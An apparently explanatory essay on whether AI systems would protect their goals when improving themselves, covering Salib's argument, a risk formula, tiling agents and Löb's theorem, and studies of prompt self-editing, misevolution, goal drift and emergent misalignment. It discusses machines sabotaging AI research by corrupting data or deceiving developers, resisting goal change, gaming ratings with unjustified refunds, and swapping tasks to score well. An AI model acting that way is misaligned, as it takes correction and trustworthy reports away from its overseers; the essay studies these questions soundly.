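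A machine could copy its reward function into a successor, but with current methods it couldn't copy just its fondness for bending metal, because that is spread across billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret. It could copy all its weights exactly, and then the copies would have the same goals. Salib thinks they might still compete, because training rewards a network only for what it does itself, so its goals will probably refer to itself. This seems less certain than he suggests. As long as nobody else is bending metal, a machine that wants to do the bending itself behaves the same as one that just wants the metal bent, so training can't favour the first goal over the second, and a machine with the second goal would welcome a million copies.

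The machine could lose the outcome it wants, just as Ana would lose her bridge if the hypnotist changed her aim without harming her in any other way. Being replaced is not the danger in itself, and Salib accepts that a machine might gladly give way to a successor that shared its priorities perfectly.

### The order in which three abilities arrive

According to Salib, whether a machine declines to improve itself depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that improvement could change its goals, and making sure that the improved version keeps them. The third ability is alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to have the goals that people want it to have, but here means that the machine gets its improved version to keep the machine's own goals.

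Ana enrolled in engineering school before she suspected that it could change what she wanted. If a friend had warned her in her third year, she might have stopped there until she found some way to protect her aim. If the warning had come before she enrolled, she might have stayed in the village. And if she had already known a reliable way to protect her aim, she could have studied as much as she liked, warned or not. The same three abilities can therefore lead to quite different results, depending on which comes first:

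| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the machine does | Salib's first rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
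| Align, see the danger, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the danger | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile. If a machine can align before it can improve, it can improve safely as soon as it learns how, regardless of when it first saw the risk. Yet Salib rates the danger as low if the machine saw the risk before it could align, and high if it saw the risk afterwards.

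He expects machines to gain the easier abilities first. To see the danger, a machine only has to know that it has goals and that a more capable machine might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must know this and also be able to do advanced research on machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable machine than to build one with the right goals. Human abilities follow the same order. Most people can understand a film about dangerous machines, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

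If Salib is right, a machine about as capable as a person will see the danger of improving itself but have no safe way to do it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the machines get to decide, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. On a Lawfare podcast, he called the danger in this case "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

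He also argues that the other orders, even if likely, would be less worrying than they look. If alignment were easier than improvement, for instance, people should solve it soon, since they already know how to improve AI. But a machine's alignment problem may be easier than ours. A machine that wants metal bent has one simple goal to pass on, while people want a machine that respects everything they care about. The machine might solve its problem before we solve ours, and its solution might not help us.

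An AI that sees a danger also may not act on it. Salib reports that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could explain why an improved AI might threaten the original, but this doesn't show that it would have turned down an improvement. A model can also help to improve itself without considering its goals, as Zhang and Li's model may have done when it edited its own weights to get better at mathematics. Salib sets aside systems that are unaware of their goals, because he is answering an argument about agents that pursue goals deliberately. But he calls the possibility that people will use these unaware systems to improve AI a serious danger.

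### How much risk is worth taking?

Even if improvement might cost an agent its goal, it may still be the agent's best chance of getting what it wants. This depends on four numbers:

- p is the chance of the outcome if the agent doesn't improve.
- q is the chance if it improves and keeps its goal.
- r is the chance if it improves and loses its goal.
- d is the probability that improving makes it lose its goal.

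If the agent improves, its overall chance of getting the outcome is

(1 − d) · q + d · r

As long as q is greater than r, this is higher than p when

d < (q − p) / (q − r)

For Ana, q is 0.60 and r is 0.05, as in the hypnotist's offer. Suppose that at nineteen she has a 20% chance of getting the bridge built without any training, perhaps by lobbying officials. The limit is then 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, so she should go to engineering school even if she thinks it will *probably* make her stop caring about the bridge.

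Suppose that at twenty-nine she still wants the bridge and has a 55% chance of getting it built. A doctorate abroad would raise this to 60% if she kept her aim. The highest risk of losing interest that she should accept is now 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so if she thinks the doctorate carries a risk of at least one in eight, she should stay where she is.

An agent should therefore accept much more risk when its prospects are poor than when it is already likely to succeed. If Ana refuses to study at nineteen, she may keep her aim for life, but the village probably won't get its bridge.

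Some agents would never reach the point where caution is worthwhile. Ana becomes more careful because a probability can't go above 1, so the more likely her bridge already is, the less she can gain. A paperclip maker has no such limit, because it can always make more paperclips. Suppose it expects to make a million as it is, a billion if it improves and keeps its goal, and none if it loses its goal. By the same formula, it should improve as long as the risk of losing its goal is below 99.9%. If Salib's machine cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should take almost any gamble with such a large possible gain, unless it has a safer way to get the same result.

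Waiting might be safer. An agent that doesn't improve today might improve next year, once it has found a way to protect its goal, and p should include that possibility. So Salib expects machines to pause self-improvement, not give it up. Ana could likewise spend a year talking to engineers before she enrols.

But waiting is worthwhile only if the agent will still be around to benefit. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. If a machine expects its developers to replace it next month, its p may be as low as 0.10, and with Ana's other figures the limit would be about 91%. Competition between developers could therefore make machines *more* willing to risk their goals.

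An agent can also reduce the harm that losing its goal would do. If Ana signed a binding contract to pay for the bridge, and this raised r from 0.05 to 0.40, the limit for the doctorate would rise from 9% to 25%.

The formula can give the wrong answer if the agent's estimate of d is wrong. If Ana, at nineteen, estimates d at 20% when it is really 80%, she will enrol when she should stay at home.

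### Improvements that may leave the goal alone

Some improvements carry little risk to a goal. Ana can buy a faster computer or a better survey of the river without worrying that she'll stop caring about the villagers. A machine could likewise run on more processors, consult a better database or build small, specialised tools. If d is close to zero, even a slight gain is worth having.

Salib agrees that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but says a machine might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He adds that a large enough increase in speed could change an agent's goals. A human brain copied into a computer and run at enormous speed would find it hard to deal with slow physical objects and would solve problems differently from the original person, so it might come to want different things.

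These are good points about extreme increases in speed, but they don't apply to modest ones. Developers can already rent processors by the hour, so a machine with money and an internet connection wouldn't need a factory.

A machine could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems might first build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. They could do this as people did with them, by training the successor to follow instructions on hard tasks and relying on it to behave similarly elsewhere.

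Small risks add up, though. If each step has a 2% chance of destroying the goal, independently of the others, the chance of losing it within twenty steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A machine that took only steps it trusted might therefore stop early. But it might be far more capable than any person by then, so its caution wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

### People take the risk too

People take degrees, learn to meditate and use drugs that help them concentrate, usually without worrying that they'll end up with different goals. Perhaps machines won't worry either, but the human case may be different. People's general values usually change slowly, so the risk is often small. Someone in Ana's position at nineteen also has a lot to gain. And people mostly improve by learning, which human brains evolved to do.

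Changing the brain directly would be much more dangerous, as Yudkowsky argued in 2009. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one part can disrupt the rest. For example, the front of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is relatively larger in humans than in other apes, but enlarging it further might not make people smarter.

He uses Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, to show what could go wrong. People with this condition are extremely sociable, and as children they don't show the usual fear of strangers. They often speak early and have large vocabularies, but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. According to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the front is spared, so signals from the front have more influence than they should. If Deacon is right, changing the balance between parts of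 the brain can change a person's feelings about other people as well as her abilities.

Yudkowsky expected the danger to grow with each change to a person's brain. The first might work, but the second would start from a brain that evolution had never tested, and the third from an even stranger one. The person's goals might also shift too gradually for her to notice.

Bostrom has suggested a rough test for such enhancements. If a change has only advantages and could easily have arisen by mutation, we should ask why evolution hasn't already made it. Sometimes the answer is harmless. A brain that used much more energy would have been a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but many people today could easily eat more. Evolution may also have rejected a change because it led to fewer surviving children, which someone who wants to build a bridge may not mind.

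### Who decides whether a machine improves?

A machine might have good reasons to stay as it is and still have no choice, because a company that wants a better model can retrain the old one or build a replacement. Salib accepts that people may push AI beyond human ability without self-improving machines. He observes that leading American companies defend their pace by saying that competitors in China would continue if they stopped.

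AI systems already do much of the work of building new AI models. According to an Anthropic essay summarised in *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), people wrote all the code before 2023, then chatbots helped them, later agents wrote code on their own, and now agents delegate work to other agents. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes AI systems taking over more of the work of writing the code, building the training environments and running the evaluations for smarter models.

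This shows who does the work, but not who decides that it should happen. A model can write all the code for its successor without having any say in whether the company trains that successor or what goals it should have. Zhang and Li's model, for example, wrote its own edits but had no say in the test those edits had to pass. Machines can therefore improve without evaluating whether improvement serves their goals, and in that case Salib's argument gives no reason to expect slower improvement.

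But the more of the work machines do, the more easily they could obstruct it. Salib's third claim is that machines might cooperate to prevent improvement more easily than people do, because they could show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's actions, and at first only a few machines would be capable of improving themselves. They might also sabotage people's attempts to build better AI by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that mislead researchers.

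Letting the machines see each other's code may not help much. Salib admits that each would have to understand the other's code, but his first claim relies on goals being hidden among billions of weights. He presents sabotage as a way that machines might save people from themselves. This is even less reassuring, because machines that could deceive their developers and secretly damage their work would be dangerous even if they never improved.

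A few less cautious machines could also make the others' restraint ineffective. Suppose nine machines refuse to improve themselves because their goals concern some future outcome, while a tenth aims only to answer the question in front of it. The tenth has no reason to resist improvement, so it may become the most capable. A developer choosing which machine to train further would probably also pick the tenth.

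### Can an agent prove that its successor will keep its goal?

Yudkowsky contrasted the brain with an AI built from clean, separate parts. He thought such an AI could make a billion successive changes to itself with a guarantee that each was correct. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goal through all of them, it would need the risk of losing that goal to be only about one in ten billion per change.

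Testing can't establish anything like that. A successor with a 0.3% failure rate would still pass 1,000 independent tests without a failure about one time in twenty. A proof could do better, because it can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that accept a successor only if they can prove it is safe. They called these "tiling agents" because each agent approves a similar one, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a simple setting with fixed logical rules, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, poses an obstacle.

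Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is good by the standard of its goal. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system but finds proofs faster. It reasons like this:

1. If the successor does something, it must have found a proof in T that the action is good.
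2. I want to conclude that the action really is good.
3. For that, I need to know that if T proves an action is good, then it is good.
4. I can use only T to prove things, so T would have to show that its own proofs can be trusted.

Löb's theorem blocks the last step. Writing □S for "T can prove S", it says:

If T can prove that □S implies S, then T can already prove S.

So the agent can trust its successor's proof that an action is good only if T can already prove that the action is good without relying on that trust. The agent would have to check every possible action in advance, which would leave little point in building a faster successor.

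The theorem is easier to believe if we take S to be an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1. Showing that □S implies S then means showing that T never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel had already proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit to other statements.

Imagine that Ana does all her calculations from one handbook and may rely only on what she can establish from it. She hires an apprentice who uses the same handbook and works faster. He tells her that a cable is strong enough. To take his word for it, Ana would have to establish from the handbook that the handbook is always right, and she can't. She has to redo his calculation, so he saves her no time.

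Ana could give the apprentice a simpler handbook and use her own to show that it is reliable. Similarly, an agent can use a stronger system to prove that its successor's weaker system is sound. But the successor then needs an even weaker system for *its* successor, and so on. If the first agent has ten levels of trust to use up, the chain ends after ten successors. Each has a weaker basis for its proofs than the one before, whereas an agent trying to improve itself wants its successors to have a stronger one.

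Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but said these only partly solved the underlying problem. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it can rely only on probabilities, as any agent in the real world must.

Later work has made progress by using probabilities. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way for a reasoner to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and learn to trust its own future judgments. This avoids the obstacle because the reasoner doesn't need a proof that those judgments are right. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and they cover the reasoner's beliefs, not an agent's actions.

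A theorem from 2025 by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an agent will see no advantage in changing how it makes decisions. It assumes that the agent's probabilities fit together perfectly and that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt to relax these assumptions by allowing the agent to be slightly wrong about whether its later self will choose the best action. If the error is at most ε, no self-modification can look better than staying the same by more than ε. But the result doesn't guarantee that the error will shrink as the agent learns.

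Some people doubt that this obstacle matters much in practice. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, suggests keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while everything below it becomes more powerful. The agent would then never have to approve a change to the level that does the checking. This might make it easier to argue that the system will behave well, but it would rule out improvements to the fixed level.

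### Why these proofs don't reach neural networks

To prove that a successor has the same goal, an agent must be able to state the goal precisely. A neural network's goal isn't written in a form that a proof could use. If Salib's machine values bending metal, it would have to discover this from its weights before it could prove that a successor values it too.

Another difficulty is proving things about the real world. "T proves that this action is good" makes sense for a move in chess, where the rules are fixed. To prove that an action will get a bridge built, an agent would need exact assumptions about steel, floods and officials, and the proof would be only as reliable as those assumptions. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about neural networks, such as that tiny changes to a particular picture won't change how a network labels it, but they are far from being able to prove what a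 network will try to do over the next ten years.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI trained by current methods might one day learn to edit its own weights or design a much more comprehensible AI. Proofs about the new system might then be possible. But the old system would still have to work out its own goals before it could transfer them, and if it made a mistake, even a perfect proof would guarantee the wrong goal.

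Without proofs, a machine would have to test its successors and accept some risk, much as developers do. Even tests of ability can mislead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, usually by building on the versions that score best on programming problems. They found that an agent's score is a poor predictor of how capable its descendants will be. We should be even more careful about using test scores to predict what those descendants will want.

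According to Transformer, the alignment researcher Jan Leike doesn't think people are ready to align AI systems smarter than themselves. He hopes they can start with a much easier task, building a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. If this works, the model might find the alignment method that Salib's cautious machines are waiting for. A machine with the wrong goals could then use that method to make sure its successors kept them.

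## What happens to values when today's AI systems modify themselves or are retrained?

Nobody can yet read a neural network's goals from its weights, so researchers compare what an AI system writes and does before and after a change. They have studied changes ranging from editing a few lines of instructions to retraining the whole network.

### Systems that edit their own instructions

The six models in Stroganov's experiments could rewrite their system prompts up to 20 times or declare that they had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal and could do anything with the tools, including nothing. In others it had to create a happier version of itself or a better one, and it decided what "happier" or "better" meant. Each model did three runs under each instruction, which makes 54 in all. Here is how many ended because the model chose to stop:

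| Model | No goal (of 3) | "Happier" (of 3) | "Better" (of 3) | Total (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. The models that always stopped also rejected far more of their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of the prompts it drafted, while GPT-4o discarded less than 4%.

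Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's "better" runs by hand to see whether the model would stop if it had more time. It was still revising the prompt after 101 versions. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new. Version 50, which GPT-4o described as a remarkable evolution, kept the eight sections of version 49 and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering".

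Gemini-3 Pro changed more dramatically. In one "happier" run it became the Weaver, who enjoyed tying ideas together, and then replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. A few versions later it returned to the Weaver. If the Weaver's love of connection had been a final goal, the argument for goal preservation would lead us to expect its successor to share it. But the model's instruction was to become happier, so each persona may have been only a means to that end, which it could drop when another looked more promising.

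#### The values that kept coming back

Stroganov used a language model to pick out the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except in GPT-4o, where it appeared in only four. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power.

These common values already appeared in the first prompts, so the models probably had them before they edited anything. To check this, Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without giving them tools to modify themselves. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, though the differences were small.

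The wording changed more than the list of common values suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point stopped using words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but Sonnet may have removed the word as unnecessary for the behaviour to continue.

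The models' emphasis also depended on the question. On average, 99% of the prompts that models wrote to become "better" mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those they wrote to become "happier". Suppose Ana wrote a page every New Year about what mattered to her, and she left out the villagers in the years when she asked herself how to be happy. She might have stopped caring about them, or she might just have been answering a different question.

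#### Did the edits change anything?

Stroganov also checked whether the edits made to become "better" affected the models' answers. He took questions that a model had used to test a new prompt and had that model answer them under both the old prompt and the new one. The model then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

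GPT-4o gave no consistent verdict in any of 20 comparisons, even though they covered edits from the beginning of the run to near the end. Grok-4 could not distinguish the answers in 12 of 20. GPT-5.1 chose the answer from its older prompt in eight cases and the newer one in three, so its edits were apparently making it worse. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the newer answer in seven cases out of ten, but mostly in comparisons between its first prompt and no prompt.

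This makes the long GPT-4o run weaker evidence for stable values than it first seems. The prompt still contained the common values after 101 versions, but the edits had no detectable effect on the answers, so the run barely tested whether values stay stable when a system changes. The weights also stayed the same, so the same network judged versions 1 and 100.

Stroganov notes that he measured how stable values were in the text of the prompts, not in the models' behavior. He also ran each combination of model and instruction only three times. The Claude models did well in the study, but a Claude model classified the values and Claude helped write the paper. He acknowledges that this help with the writing could be a source of bias.

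### Revising values while pursuing a score

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave their agents an outcome to bring about, which Stroganov's models lacked. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 5 that improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Between sessions it kept only the code and notes it had saved and a file of instructions, which included a short statement of its values.

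Each of the four statements was based on one of the broad groups in Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Agents given the openness statement were told to prefer bold transformations to safe, small adjustments, while those given the conservation statement were told to reuse proven approaches. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read unrelated text of about the same length.

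At first the agents couldn't change these statements, and the statements affected how they solved the tasks and how well they scored. One of the six tasks was a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon. Every agent with the openness statement ended up with a program that searched freely over small cells or used a method called graph cuts, while every agent with the conservation statement kept to a simpler search by columns and scored lower. Across all six tasks, agents with the openness statement did better than agents given no values, and agents with the conservation statement did worse.

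The statements had less influence when the agents had fewer decisions to make. In a version of the sliding-tile game 2048 where agents could rewrite the whole program, the average scores for the different statements were 1.81 standard deviations apart. When the researchers fixed the program's main engine and let the agents adjust only its settings, the gap fell to 0.70.

#### What happened when the agents could revise their values

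Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task and let the agents edit their value statements in every session. They ran each version ten times. Here are the average scores on test cases that the agents never saw:

| Starting statement | Agent can't revise it | Agent can revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
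| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages fell from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Openness got significantly worse, conservation got significantly better, and the other four showed no detectable change. Liang and colleagues found in a preliminary reading of the revised statements that most had become highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length.

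They didn't test why this happened. The simplest explanation is that all the agents were trying to raise the same score on the same problem. If an agent edits its statement after each session to record what worked, general advice about boldness or caution will gradually turn into advice about polygons. Agents that began with opposite statements would learn many of the same lessons, so their statements and scores would become more alike.

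The extra length may also have weakened the original advice. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement in three ways, as rules, as a list of outcomes to weigh, and as a description of someone's character. Each version was about 40 words longer, and all three scored lower than the original, two of them significantly. We can't tell whether the length or the new wording was responsible, but the two significant drops were nearly as large as the drop after agents revised the statement themselves.

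The model may instead have returned to its usual habits. Agents that started with no values scored about 550,000 whether or not they could revise their statements, and the average scores for openness and conservation both moved towards that figure. Testing the revised statements on a different task, such as the game 2048, would help to separate these explanations, because statements that contained mostly advice about polygons should be little use there.

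Some of the narrowing may be due to chance. The highest and lowest of six averages are often less extreme in a repeat experiment, and the improvement for conservation was only just significant (p = .045) and was one of six comparisons.

It is also odd that the openness agents did worse. An agent that revised its values only to raise its score, and correctly judged what would raise it, would have left the openness statement unchanged. But these agents didn't know other statements existed, so they couldn't find out how good theirs was. Pursuing a goal gave them a reason to look for values that worked better, but didn't ensure that they found any.

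#### How close is this to Ana?

This experiment comes closest to Ana's case because the agent works towards an outcome over many sessions, gets better at it and may change its values. But the values it could change were working dispositions, or preferences about how to do the job. Suppose a teacher tells Ana when she is nineteen to always try the bold design first. By the time she is twenty-nine, her notebook contains nothing about boldness and a lot about how deep to drive piles into gravel. She has replaced a general rule with knowledge about her river, much as she replaced timber with steel cable, and she may still want the bridge as much as ever.

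The researchers gave the agents a task and a way of scoring it, and told them to leave both unchanged. The results therefore show how an agent's working values adapt to a fixed goal, but we can't use them to predict whether it would keep that goal if it were free to choose another.

### Learning from memories, tools and practice

Ana's taste for official praise grew without a moment when she was likely to notice the change, and AI systems can change in a similar way when they save memories, build tools or practise. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean the unintended harmful effects of an agent's attempts to improve itself.

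#### Memory

In one experiment, an AI agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and wrote itself notes on the strategies that had worked. Its weights didn't change, but when it had the notes to read, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on its past experience. When they told it to treat the notes as a reference and decide independently, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%. This supports their explanation but leaves most of the fall in refusals unexplained. They compared the agent with notes to one without. A further comparison using unrelated text, like Liang and colleagues', would be useful because any long passage about programming might make an agent more willing to write whatever code someone asks for.

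Another agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved stably until round 60 and then became much less safe. According to the records, shortly before this the agent had received a high rating after refunding a customer who had no good claim to the money. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings and began to act accordingly.

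This is similar to what happened to Ana at the official dinners, but it happened much faster because the agent could read about one successful refund in its memory and apply the lesson to the next customer. Ten queries are a small test, so the exact timing may not be reliable.

The researchers also wrote 40 histories of past successes and failures and gave them to seven models as memories. In one, a medical agent reassured someone with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. They never did so without the memories. A reminder to think independently reduced the figure to 51.4%.

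If the reminder made an agent stop giving bad refunds, the agent probably still had its old aims, but its memories had misled it about how to achieve them. An agent that had come to want high ratings for their own sake would have no reason to stop just because someone told it to think again. Where the reminder failed, the agent's aims may have changed, its memories may still have been misleading it, or it may have paid little attention to the reminder.

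#### Tools and teamwork

Agents can also save the tools they build and reuse them. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the same program on medical records and left in the patients' ages and postal codes, which could have identified them. In a more systematic set of 25 tests, eight models made or used tools unsafely about two-thirds of the time.

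These agents look careless, and their values probably hadn't changed. Telling agents to be careful made a large difference in a related test, where they had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time, but it refused 69.0% of the time when the researchers told it to assess safety first.

A system's values can also seem to change when only the arrangement of its parts does. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve how a group of agents divided up coding work. The resulting arrangement produced three answers independently, then combined them or chose among them. The language model and its weights stayed the same, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that chose an answer tended to favour the most detailed one, and harmful code is worse when it is detailed.

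Human committees can behave like this too. If Ana's firm asks three engineers for bridge designs and always picks the most impressive drawing, its bridges may become grander even though no engineer's taste has changed.

#### Practice

The other systems retrained their own networks. In one, called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues tested several Absolute Zero models and one model that had trained on planning tasks it generated itself, and all of them had become less safe. The researchers also ran the training themselves and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps, whereas the customer-service agent had changed suddenly.

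The problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the models weren't copying bad behaviour. Shao and colleagues tried to repair one model with a short round of safety training. This raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

A model that practised using a computer completely lost some of its caution. It began carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicking on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided. Shao and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability while learning something else.

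If forgetting is the right explanation, later training disrupted what the model had learned about recognising and avoiding certain dangers, but didn't make it favour fraud. Ana would be in a similar position if engineering school left her unable to remember which officials were corrupt. She might do more harm as a result, but that wouldn't mean she had started to value corruption.

### Measuring drift from one round to the next

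Developers would like to notice such changes before they build up. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a system's current answers with its first ones:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

The first three terms measure how far an answer has moved from the original in meaning, word choice and layout. The last measures how far the overall pattern of answers has shifted. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match people's judgments about which answers had drifted, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44.

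They tested this on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and answering factual questions truthfully. A small language model attempted each task, received feedback in a new prompt and tried again, for up to 20 rounds. Its weights didn't change. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. Scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, but only 3.8% in truthfulness.

The truthfulness tasks also accounted for all 170 recorded violations of the researchers' rules. More than half were fabrications, and most of the rest were overconfident claims. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that as the model gets better at writing fluent answers, it may also become more likely to make things up.

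Despite its name, the index doesn't measure goals. Suppose Ana writes to the regional office asking for a footbridge, in two plain paragraphs. Ten years later she makes the same request in a longer letter with headings and lists. The two letters might differ by 0.1 in meaning, 0.3 in vocabulary, 0.9 in format and 0.2 in distribution, which gives an index of about 0.32, the average for the coding tasks. If she instead resends the original letter with only the name of the river changed, the index will be close to zero, even though she is now asking for a bridge in a different place.

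Correcting a mistake also counts as drift, since the corrected answer is further from the first one. As Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, a system that had the wrong goal from the beginning could have a perfect score.

Their results are also hard to interpret because they didn't test a system without their safeguards, though they say it would probably drift more. They also give two different figures for the share of tasks on which the model settled down before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%. Developers could still treat a high index as a reason to examine a system more closely, as long as they don't assume that a low one means its goals are intact.

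### Training on one narrow skill

Ana might worry that a single bad course could affect her whole character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in language models and called it emergent misalignment. They took models that developers had already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws.

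According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither dataset produced the broad change. The educational examples also taught the model to write insecure code, so learning to write such code was not enough to cause the change, and the code's apparent purpose made a difference.

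The same distinction makes sense for people. Ana could spend a term studying how bridges collapse without becoming a worse person. If she spent the term hiding cracks from inspectors, she would learn some of the same facts, but she would also practice deceiving people. She might then find it easier to deceive them about other things.

There are at least two possible explanations for what happened to the models. They may have learned a new, malicious way of behaving that they applied everywhere. Or the new training may have weakened the earlier training that made them behave well, so that older habits reappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as a loss in its full title, which says that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment. Both explanations predict worse behaviour, but a developer would have to remove the new behaviour in the first case and restore the effects of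 the earlier training in the second.

Different tests may explain why Betley and colleagues' result with secure code seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that models became less safe by practising harmless coding problems. Betley and colleagues tested whether models would say troubling things in reply to general questions, while Shao and colleagues mostly tested whether models would still behave safely when someone made a harmful request. A model could stop refusing such requests without suggesting anything harmful itself, just as a person can become too obliging without becoming cruel. The training also differed: Betley and colleagues' models imitated examples that people had selected, while the Absolute Zero models learned from problems they had invented.

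### Words, conduct and goals

We could learn what Ana values from what she writes in a grant application or from how she spends her evenings. To learn her final goal, we would also need to know what she would do if the bridge no longer brought her other benefits, such as praise or interesting work. These sources can conflict, since she might write movingly about the villagers in an application she is making only for her career.

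The experiments used the first two kinds of evidence:

| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stroganov | The system prompt | Stated values, and in a smaller test, whether models could tell their old and new answers apart |
| Liang and colleagues | The agent's written values, notes and code | Behaviour, through scores and programs, with a preliminary reading of the stated values |
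| Shao and colleagues | Memory, tools, division of work or weights | Behaviour, mainly refusals and unsafe actions |
| Sahoo and colleagues | The prompt and feedback for each new attempt | Behaviour, through quality, broken rules and distance from the first answers |
| Betley and colleagues, as summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* | The weights | Behaviour, through code and answers to general questions |

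None of them measured final goals directly. Researchers have also found that some models act to keep their existing values during training.

With one change, Liang and colleagues' experiment could test more directly whether an agent wants to solve its problem or only to score well. The researchers could let the agent edit its task as well as its values, so that it could replace the difficult polygon problem with one that gave full marks for a square. An agent that wanted only a high score would make the switch. An agent that kept the original problem might want to solve it, but it might also be following instructions out of habit, so the researchers would have to repeat the test after telling the agent that nobody minded which problem it chose.
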